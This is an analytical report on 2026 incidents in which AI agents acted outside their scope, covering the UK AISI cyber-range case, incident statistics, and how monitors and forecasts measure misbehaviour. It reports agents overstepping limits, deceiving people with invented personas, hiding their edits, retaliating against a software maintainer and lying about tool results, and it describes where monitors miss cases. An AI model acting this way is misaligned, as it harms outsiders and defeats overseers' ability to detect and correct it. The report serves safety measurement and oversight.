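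Google had three similar cases, which became public in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Willison relays Google's statement that its model ended each intrusion when it found that it had entered a real company's systems. Google had known about the cases since July but decided they did not warrant disclosure because the model had stopped and caused no harm. Anthropic's research model also stopped in its original run, so Google would need to replay its three cases to show that its model stops reliably.

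### When testers open the door on purpose

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In July 2026, it was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network on which agents practise attacks, with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none.

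Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then invented people to vouch for the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

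One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so the ten runs were not fully independent. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour.

The environment had a misconfigured prompt in some runs, as well as an open connection. The prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope, which gave it an incentive to do so, much as impossible tasks did for OpenAI's agents. But AISI reports that in other runs the agent went beyond its scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. This is the best evidence in the case that the faulty prompts were not the whole cause. A count would strengthen it, but AISI's summary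 does not give the number of runs, out of ten, that had a correct prompt.

AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The omission made the test more permissive, but it did not require the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that the deception emerged because the agent was pursuing its task.

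AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and had never seen an agent aim social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) at real people. But AISI can vouch only that the behaviour was new to its own tests, and it was still checking past evaluations for similar behaviour when it made the claim. Earlier models could probably also write a persuasive message or open an account. The evidence for a new propensity is better than for a new capability, because AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and reports nothing comparable from those tests. However, the new range and the faulty prompts may also have contributed.

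### A fault, a choice and an old judgement

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have wrongly lumped these incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident, and AISI connected its agents on purpose. Martin says in Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." AISI's general security monitoring did catch the activity within about three days, but AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Live monitoring could have shortened all of these incidents, but it would not explain why the models acted as they did.

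How much blame falls on the model depends partly on whether its internet access was accidental or deliberate. Anthropic had told its models that they had no access to the real internet. An accidental connection made this false, so the models had a reason to think the internet was simulated. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to download tools, so they had less reason to assume that everyone they met online was part of the exercise. The AISI case is therefore somewhat stronger evidence about propensity, although AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

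The remedies differ too. Testers can prevent an accident by checking every connection before a run. A deliberate choice needs a justification instead, because realism is valuable in this kind of test. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought it needed purpose-built monitoring. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time rather than allowing it by default.

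An outdated risk judgement, like AISI's acceptance of open access, is harder to spot because the models improve while the test setting stays the same. A configuration check would not have found a mistake, since the network was set up as AISI intended. Evaluators can catch such judgements by reviewing old permissions whenever a more capable model arrives.

Most real cases mix these problems. AISI's incident combined a deliberate choice, an old judgement and misconfigured prompts. Anthropic's incident began with an accident. But Anthropic also admits that a range of fictional companies can seem low-risk because nothing in it is real, and that it has to rethink this as models improve. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its search. It also paused some AI training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).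 UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets a stricter standard for future test environments, which must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Running the same models again

METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents may clarify some of this. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review AISI's own incident too, but the scope was still to be settled. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from either. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues is separate and covers Anthropic's general risk report.

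AISI has tried to recreate its incident in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These attacks count against the idea that the model acted only because it misunderstood its surroundings. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

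Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether to credit better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Any safe rerun will have this problem, because it will be a simulation and the model may recognise it as one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has said it believes it is in a simulation. This seems right for Mythos 5, which concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

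Testers would have to rerun the same models in corrected copies of the original tests, sealed off from the outside world, to settle how much the environments contributed. Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise does not meet this standard, because Anthropic deliberately kept a central fault by leaving the only solution out of scope. In a fuller experiment, testers would correct the faults one at a time by telling the model the truth about its network, listing the systems in scope, making the task solvable and providing a working way to stop. Each run would need to start without accounts or messages left by earlier agents.

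If the misbehaviour disappeared after one of these corrections, the corrected fault was probably necessary for it. A few clean runs would not show this. Even if Mythos 5 did nothing wrong in 43 corrected runs, the same number of runs AISI gave it, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. But if it still targeted outsiders when it had true instructions, a solvable task and a working exit, the faults could not be the main explanation.

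## Does a rising count of incidents mean that agents are getting worse?

Investigators can rerun a single incident under corrected conditions. Nobody can do that for the hundreds of cases that ordinary users report each month, and the public mostly hears about those as a total. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects such reports, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). A total like this is the product of four quantities:

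$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{incident rate} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share reported}.$$

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, and the *incident rate* is the number of incidents per unit of that use. The *share detected* is the fraction of incidents that someone notices, and the *share reported* is the fraction of those that reach whoever keeps the count.

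If people run agents a million times in a month and one run in 1,000 goes wrong, there are 1,000 incidents. If users notice a fifth of these and publicly report 5% of those they notice, the public count is 10. If the number of runs, the failure rate, the share noticed and the share reported then each grow by half, the count rises to about 51. This is a fivefold increase, although each run is only one and a half times as likely to go wrong.

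### Why all four have been changing

Exposure has almost certainly grown. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists several models and agent tools released between November 2025 and March 2026, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, which dates from November. Runs have also become longer, so each session has more opportunities for incidents.

The incident rate has risen in some newer models and fallen in others. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often than its predecessor, while Anthropic's newer models tried to leave the sandbox less often than its older ones. "Misbehaviour" covers many different actions, each with its own rate.

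The number of incidents counted depends partly on who looks for them. The two hacked companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so these incidents would probably never have been counted if Anthropic had not searched its own records. Incidents found in old records are also counted later than they happened, and one break-in from January became public only months later. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If that is right, the count could fall while agents' behaviour gets worse.

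Reporting by developers changed abruptly in September 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that within two weeks the company had published a reporting framework and six more incidents.

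Many more episodes may still be unpublished. Later that month Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of them. When a developer starts publishing incidents it used to keep private, the count rises even if its agents behave exactly as before.

### Counting posts on X

The most careful attempt so far to count incidents in real use is a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London organisation that runs the Observatory. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. The search returned about 3.4 million posts. They then used a cheap language model to remove the clearly irrelevant posts, instructing it to keep anything doubtful, which left 183,420.

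A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9 on how strong the evidence was that an AI system had covertly pursued a goal its user did not want, or had done something close to that. A post without a transcript or screenshot should score 0. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and an innocent explanation must be less plausible, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. The model had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

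The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model's scores agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is respectable, but 52 posts are too few to reveal rare errors. If the model wrongly passed one screened post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 incidents would be false. But such errors should have grown roughly in step with the number of screened posts, so they would not explain a much faster rise in incidents.

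Many posts describe the same event, so the researchers removed duplicates in three stages. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, which left 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were at least loosely similar, which left 690. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts and ended with 698 incidents.

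Without this work, one incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted its user's emails would have counted 112 times. The researchers also separated six unrelated cases in which Claude had deleted data. Their decisions about Replit, a coding service, were less convincing. They counted five posts as five incidents, although in their own notes they describe two as later reports of the same events and one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. A few such errors would barely change the total.

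Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. Some of the 698 incidents also don't involve agents, such as cases in which the chatbot Grok invented payment confirmations and ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions.

### Does the rise survive a correction for use?

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase that day-to-day chance variation can't plausibly explain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also checked whether people were simply talking more about AI going wrong. They were, but that discussion grew much less than the incident count. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

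But the 1.7-fold figure adjusts for talk, not for use. Imagine that agent users wrote 18% of the screened posts in the first month and chatbot users wrote the rest. Agent use then grows 4.9-fold, chatbot use stays level, and neither kind of system becomes any more likely to misbehave. Screened posts would grow by a factor of

$$0.82 + 0.18 \times 4.9 \approx 1.7.$$

If nearly all the credible incidents came from agents, incidents would grow about 4.9-fold. These invented numbers reproduce both the study's results without any agent getting worse.

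To learn whether the rate of incidents per use changed, we have to divide the growth in incidents by the growth in use. The table shows the result for several possible values, assuming users noticed and posted the same share of incidents throughout.

| Growth in agent use | Incidents per use |
|---|---|
| None | Up 4.9-fold |
| 2-fold | Up about 2.5-fold |
| 5-fold | Flat |
| 10-fold | Down by half |

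If use doubled and users also became 50% more likely to post what they saw, the incident rate would have risen only about 1.6-fold.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues give no figures for agent use, and there seems to be no public count of agent sessions across developers for those months. The rate of incidents per session would have stayed flat if use had doubled about every seven or eight weeks. That is very fast for an established product but not for one that has just launched. OpenClaw had no users in October, so every OpenClaw incident in the study's last month came from use that started after the study began.

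The researchers write that the rise could reflect a growing propensity to scheme, wider deployment, heavier use or changes in what people report. Estimating propensity would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, which can't be counted from posts on X. The study shows that reports of credible incidents in ordinary use rose sharply, but not whether a given agent on a given job became more likely to misbehave.

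The Observatory's later figures fluctuate, which makes it harder to argue that agents are simply getting worse. IT之家's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives a daily average that peaked at 10.5 incidents in March, fell to 5.3 in June (158 incidents) and rose to 9.9 in July (306 incidents). In the 30 days to 7 August, the average reached a new high of 11.3.

These numbers halved between March and June and then doubled within a month. Changes in what people noticed and chose to post probably account for much of the swing, since agents' likelihood of misbehaving is unlikely to have changed that much that quickly, and agent use is unlikely to have halved in the spring.

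Part of July's rise may still be real. On 9 July, OpenAI published the system card for Sol, the model that overstepped more often. But on 21 July it also disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the publicity may have made users quicker to recognise and post similar behaviour. Daily figures would help, because that publicity could not have caused a rise that began before 21 July.

### The same incidents over different denominators

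Cases from testing do come with denominators, but the choice of denominator can completely change the conclusion. Most of the rates below come from tests with safeguards turned off.

| Setting | Incidents or runs | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | 6 runs | 141,006 runs reviewed | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| The same tests | 3 incidents | 141,006 runs reviewed | 2.1 per 100,000 |
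| AISI's cyber test, all models | 10 runs | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 9 runs | 43 runs | 21% |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 run | 35 runs | 2.9% |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, even though both sets of tests included Mythos 5. Most of the gap probably comes from the runs each organisation divided by. AISI used runs of a single hard challenge, all with open internet access, while Anthropic used every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In its July account, Anthropic does not say how many of those runs combined the faulty open connection, a target the model could not reach and no stated limits. If only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.6%.

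Anthropic's figure can also look far smaller. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and had searched about 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of less than one per 100 million. All of these rates are arithmetically correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A developer planning how many transcripts its staff must review might want the lowest rate. Someone deciding whether to connect a hacking test to the internet needs the rate among runs with that connection.

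AISI's overall figure of 8% combines models with very different rates, so it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The five models missing from the table did nothing unsanctioned in their 44 runs. Sol had only one event, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from below 0.1% to about 15%, and even the comparison with Mythos 5 is rough.

Clustering makes these estimates even less certain. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario and hit the same company, so they are closer to one event repeated four times than to four independent events. Counting them as one event leaves three independent events. The 95% range for the expected number is then about 0.6 to 8.8, or 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs, and its upper end is about 14 times its lower end. Treating all six runs as independent would overstate the precision, giving a range of 2.2 to 13.1 for the expected number,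 where the upper end is only about six times the lower end.

Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one agent, so the total is weak evidence of how many agents would misbehave. Similarly, a database could record the wiki episode as one incident or as 17,000, and the attack on Hugging Face as one attack or as about 700 misbehaving agents. Either choice is valid, but a series that counts events one month and agents the next can show a rise of several hundredfold when nothing has changed.

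### Rates from developers' own monitoring

Developers can measure directly how much their agents are used, because the agents run on their computers or through their services. OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding agents provides the clearest figure from internal deployment. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

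If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and each conversation corresponds to one trajectory, the rate of moderate alerts was at most about 5 per 100,000. The rate of genuine misbehaviour serious enough for such an alert may be lower, because many alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, or higher, because the monitor can miss cases. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately and found others they had not reported. This is good evidence that staff reports alone undercount incidents, but there may be others that both staff and the monitor missed.

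OpenAI's figure is close to Anthropic's 4 per 100,000, but the two are not comparable because Anthropic counted break-ins at real companies, while OpenAI counted alerts about coding sessions, some of them staged.

The best example from public use is OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 misused its browser as a calculator in 35.2 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses. The behaviour is mild, but this figure, unlike the count from X, is a rate. OpenAI defined one behaviour, looked for it in a sample of real conversations and divided the number of cases by the size of the sample. If it repeats the measurement with the next model, the two rates will be comparable even if the number of users or the amount of news coverage changes. Developers could publish the same kind of figure for how often agents delete files without permission or get round an access restriction.

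### Catalogues without a denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and METR believes most of the 24 describe real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour.

METR scores each case on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and *deception* is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model then places each case within its tier,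 rating overreach by how hard the same actions would have been for a human and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

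These results show what kinds of misbehaviour occur, which occur together and which safeguards would have worked, but they don't measure how often agents misbehave. METR's own tests produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it listed only those it found most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by this list would penalise Anthropic for describing its failures in detail.

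The absence of a type of incident from the catalogue is also weak evidence that it hasn't happened. METR says it cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe incidents. When METR later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it did find agents falsifying records of their own actions.

Broader databases are even less suited to measuring agents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, added 148 entries from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), fewer than half the incidents the Observatory found on X in July alone. The archive also covers every kind of AI. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her partners. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the archive contained only a small fraction of their cases, probably because such databases rely heavily on news stories and few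 journalists report incidents such as a deleted folder.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that is built automatically from news articles and has about 18,700 entries. The monitor's definition is broad enough to include job cuts at Barclays, a bank that was using more AI. A single entry can also cover many incidents. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all the 300-odd incidents that the Observatory recorded in July.

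The monitor also tracks incidents as a share of all AI news. The OECD notes that this share has fallen, although incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The share is a useful check on the impression that everything is getting worse, but it measures how journalists divide their attention. If a wave of product launches doubles the amount of AI news, the share of incidents can fall even if the products behave no better.

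### Choosing a unit of exposure

Aviation safety statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. They usually divide accidents by the number of flights, not only by the distance flown, because many accidents happen around take-off and landing. A 10,000-kilometre flight has the same number of take-offs and landings as a 500-kilometre flight, so an airline could appear to become safer per kilometre just by flying longer routes.

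For agents, the equivalent of a take-off may be an obstacle, such as a refused permission or a missing file. Agents in the meltdown study rarely did anything unsafe unless they met an error. Counting incidents per session would make agents look worse as sessions got longer, because a long session contains more obstacles. Counting per hour could make them look better if they spent most of each hour on routine work. A rate per obstacle would come closer to measuring propensity, and a developer could calculate it from its logs.

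Shaffer Shane and colleagues draw a different lesson from aviation. Airlines collect reports of near misses because these can reveal a weakness before it causes a crash, and reports of minor incidents with agents might do the same. The comparison is fair, but near-miss reports also increase when pilots fly more or become more willing to file them. An airline whose reports doubled in a year would want to check for both before concluding that its pilots were flying worse.

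### Why the count still matters

A lower incident rate does not reduce total harm if use grows faster than the rate falls. Suppose agents delete important files in one session out of 10,000, and people run 10 million sessions a month, causing 1,000 losses. If developers halve the rate and use grows tenfold, there will be 5,000 losses a month, even though each session is safer. People who deal with the results, such as volunteers who check code submitted to public software projects, are right to care about the total.

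The number that matters to them is the total of actual incidents, which is exposure multiplied by the incident rate. The reported count distorts this total and is probably far too low. An incident is counted only if someone on X notices the behaviour, recognises that it is unusual and is free to post about it, and many professional developers cannot share their employers' transcripts. Eastern Eye reports that software developers nevertheless posted most of this year's cases, so the count probably misses an even larger share of the incidents that happen to everyone else.

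Severity can also change while the count stays level. Most of the Observatory's incidents did no significant harm. In one, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to free the place for its user. But the Observatory says that a growing share involves more serious deception or misalignment, and growth in use alone would not change that share. The share could still rise if people gave agents more responsible jobs, or if users stopped posting about minor cases.

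The most damaging cases don't always look the most like scheming. One coding agent destroyed a system holding two and a half years of student submissions, and another, working inside Amazon's cloud business, caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain such cases better than a hidden goal does. The harm is the same under either explanation, but the remedy will be different.

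One well-documented incident can prove that a behaviour is possible, however many sessions pass without it. The study's highest-scoring incident, at 8 out of 9, happened in public use. An agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. Its owner later released its instructions, which were not designed to produce such an attack. Before this, one could reasonably have doubted that an agent would retaliate against a stranger outside a laboratory. Counting uneventful sessions would help to show how rare the behaviour is.

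According to Eastern Eye, researchers now want governments to require AI companies to monitor and report serious loss-of-control incidents. Such a rule would raise the count in its first year even if agents behaved better. To make later figures comparable, companies would also have to report how many runs they monitored, how they searched them and which models produced them.

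## How well can misbehaviour be forecast before release?

Before a model's release there are no incidents to count, so its developer has to predict them from tests. The simplest evidence is a long series of runs in which nothing goes wrong. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

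$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3,$$

$$\text{and since } \ln(1-p) \approx -p \text{ for small } p, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that a trial did not find. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, which works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

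A developer needs about 600,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate still produces 50 incidents a day. Ruling out a rate of one incident a day would take 30 million clean runs. That many may be practical for short chat replies, but even 600,000 hour-long agent runs add up to 68 years of running time, even if many run at once.

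The bound is also too low when the runs are not independent. Suppose 1,000 runs consist of 50 tasks repeated 20 times each. If the task alone determines whether the agent misbehaves, the repeats add no information, so the effective $n$ is 50 and the bound is 6%, not 0.3%. Most real tests fall between this case and full independence.

Unrepresentative tests are a bigger problem, because the bound applies only to the kinds of situation that testers sampled. In the experiments on accidental meltdowns, agents did something unsafe in one of 406 error-free runs, which gives an upper bound of just over 1%. When the researchers introduced an error, they did so in 65% of runs. More error-free runs would have lowered the bound, but it still would not have applied to tasks with errors.

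A clean record also depends on how hard testers looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial searched for harm, how many patients it studied and for how long. If a monitor catches only half of an agent's failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

Developers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test. These methods have three aims, and a method that achieves one may not achieve the others.

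| Aim | Method | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast how often a known behaviour will occur | Replay a random sample of real use and count | The replay differs from the live product |
| Discover an unknown behaviour | Search the same replays for anything new | The behaviour is too rare to appear, or the search overlooks it |
| Forecast the worst case | Extrapolate from the riskiest inputs in a small test | The worst inputs are of a kind the test lacks |

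### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which serves the first two aims. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
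4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions, and record how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Because the sample is random, the rate of a behaviour in the replies can serve directly as a forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The conversations came from public ChatGPT use by people who let OpenAI use their data. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results are about chat.

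The replays seem about as realistic to models as real use. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of the replays, about the same as for real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that the model reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 0.08% of replays and 0.12% of real conversations, compared with between 0.8% and 76% of runs in traditional evaluations.

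Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test were rarer in the simulation (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). A reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper suggests that tool errors and other surprises prompt such remarks, and that a replay without simulated tools has fewer of these surprises. If so, the replays may contain slightly too few errors, which matters because agents also tend to misbehave when they encounter errors.

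### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others in every model. A forecaster who repeated the old rates would probably also get a high correlation.

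Predicting which behaviours will become more common is a harder test of the method. Williams and colleagues report that the simulation got 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content right (92%), while OpenAI's usual hard prompts got seven right (54%), but 13 changes is a small sample. Among 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the hard prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

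Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they gave both models a score of zero every time and so could only predict no change. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation was right about all four, and the hard prompts were right about two. The forecasts for the other nine changes were retrospective, so the researchers could already have known the outcomes.

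The forecasts were "blind" in the sense that OpenAI registered them before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before the team saw the outcomes. After seeing them, the team corrected two errors that had both favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and do not treat the final comparison with hard prompts as confirmatory.

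The simulation was no more accurate overall than simply forecasting that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the actual rate changed by at least half, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts.

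| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

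The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast that assumed no change from the last model could not have done. But it also forecast that calculator misuse would fall far below the old rate, which would have led anyone relying on it to think the problem was nearly solved. The actual rate was more than three times the old one.

Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to the replay itself. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so a change in what users asked for could not have caused any error. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main fault was that the replay sent the model's replies through different software from the live product's, a fault OpenAI has since fixed.

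The replays seem to have improved. In July, the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol compared simulated and real use of GPT-5.5 and reported a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But this comparison tests only how closely the replays match real use. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but could not fairly check them because it had since changed the method. GPT-5.4 was therefore still the only release whose blind forecasts it had compared with the outcome. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old method and running it again after release.

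Outsiders without access to private data can make less accurate forecasts from public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time. This is useful to auditors, although nobody has shown that it works for other companies' models or for agents.

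### Finding a behaviour nobody is looking for

Accurate forecasts for 20 known behaviours give no information about one that is not yet known. The search in step 3 is meant to find new behaviours, but so far there has been only one to find, GPT-5.1's calculator misuse. The search found it only in retrospect, and it was fairly common, so Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was later for this same behaviour, so a method can discover a behaviour and still badly misjudge how common it will be.

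OpenAI says the method can detect behaviours as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case of such a behaviour on average, and none 37% of the time. An unfamiliar behaviour has to be more common than this to be noticed, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook among hundreds of thousands. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed they would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour is almost certain to appear that often only if it occurs in at least about 1 in 35,000 conversations. They found nothing new above that rate, but a behaviour just below it could still occur more than 280 times in every 10 million conversations.

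The assumption that the search never misses ten cases is generous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test, using the monitor that checks its staff's coding agents. The monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. In a small set of 21 real transcripts, it gave at least a 3 to 97.6% of known severe cases. OpenAI then removed each case's category from the monitor's instructions to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the severe cases, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half.

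At the time, human reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4. The monitor would usually have flagged a new and severe kind of misbehaviour, but in most cases with a grade too low for anyone to be likely to read the transcript. OpenAI said it was building extra stages to show reviewers unusual cases with lower grades. This seems an easy improvement, since the monitor was already flagging most of the cases.

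### From chat replies to long agent tasks

A chat reply changes little beyond the conversation, but an agent's action may delete a file, start a program or use up a password attempt, and the next action depends on the result. A recorded session shows only the results of the old agent's actions. If a new agent has a 95% chance of making the same choice as the old one at each step, the chance that it is still on the recorded path after 50 steps is about 8%. Once it leaves that path, the test needs a substitute environment to supply the results of its actions.

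OpenAI has another language model simulate the new agent's tools, because an agent connected to live systems might do the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used coding agents. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

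In a test of realism, another model saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and was asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The later figure for Sol was somewhat lower, at 42%. When GPT-5.4 replayed sessions it had originally carried out, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

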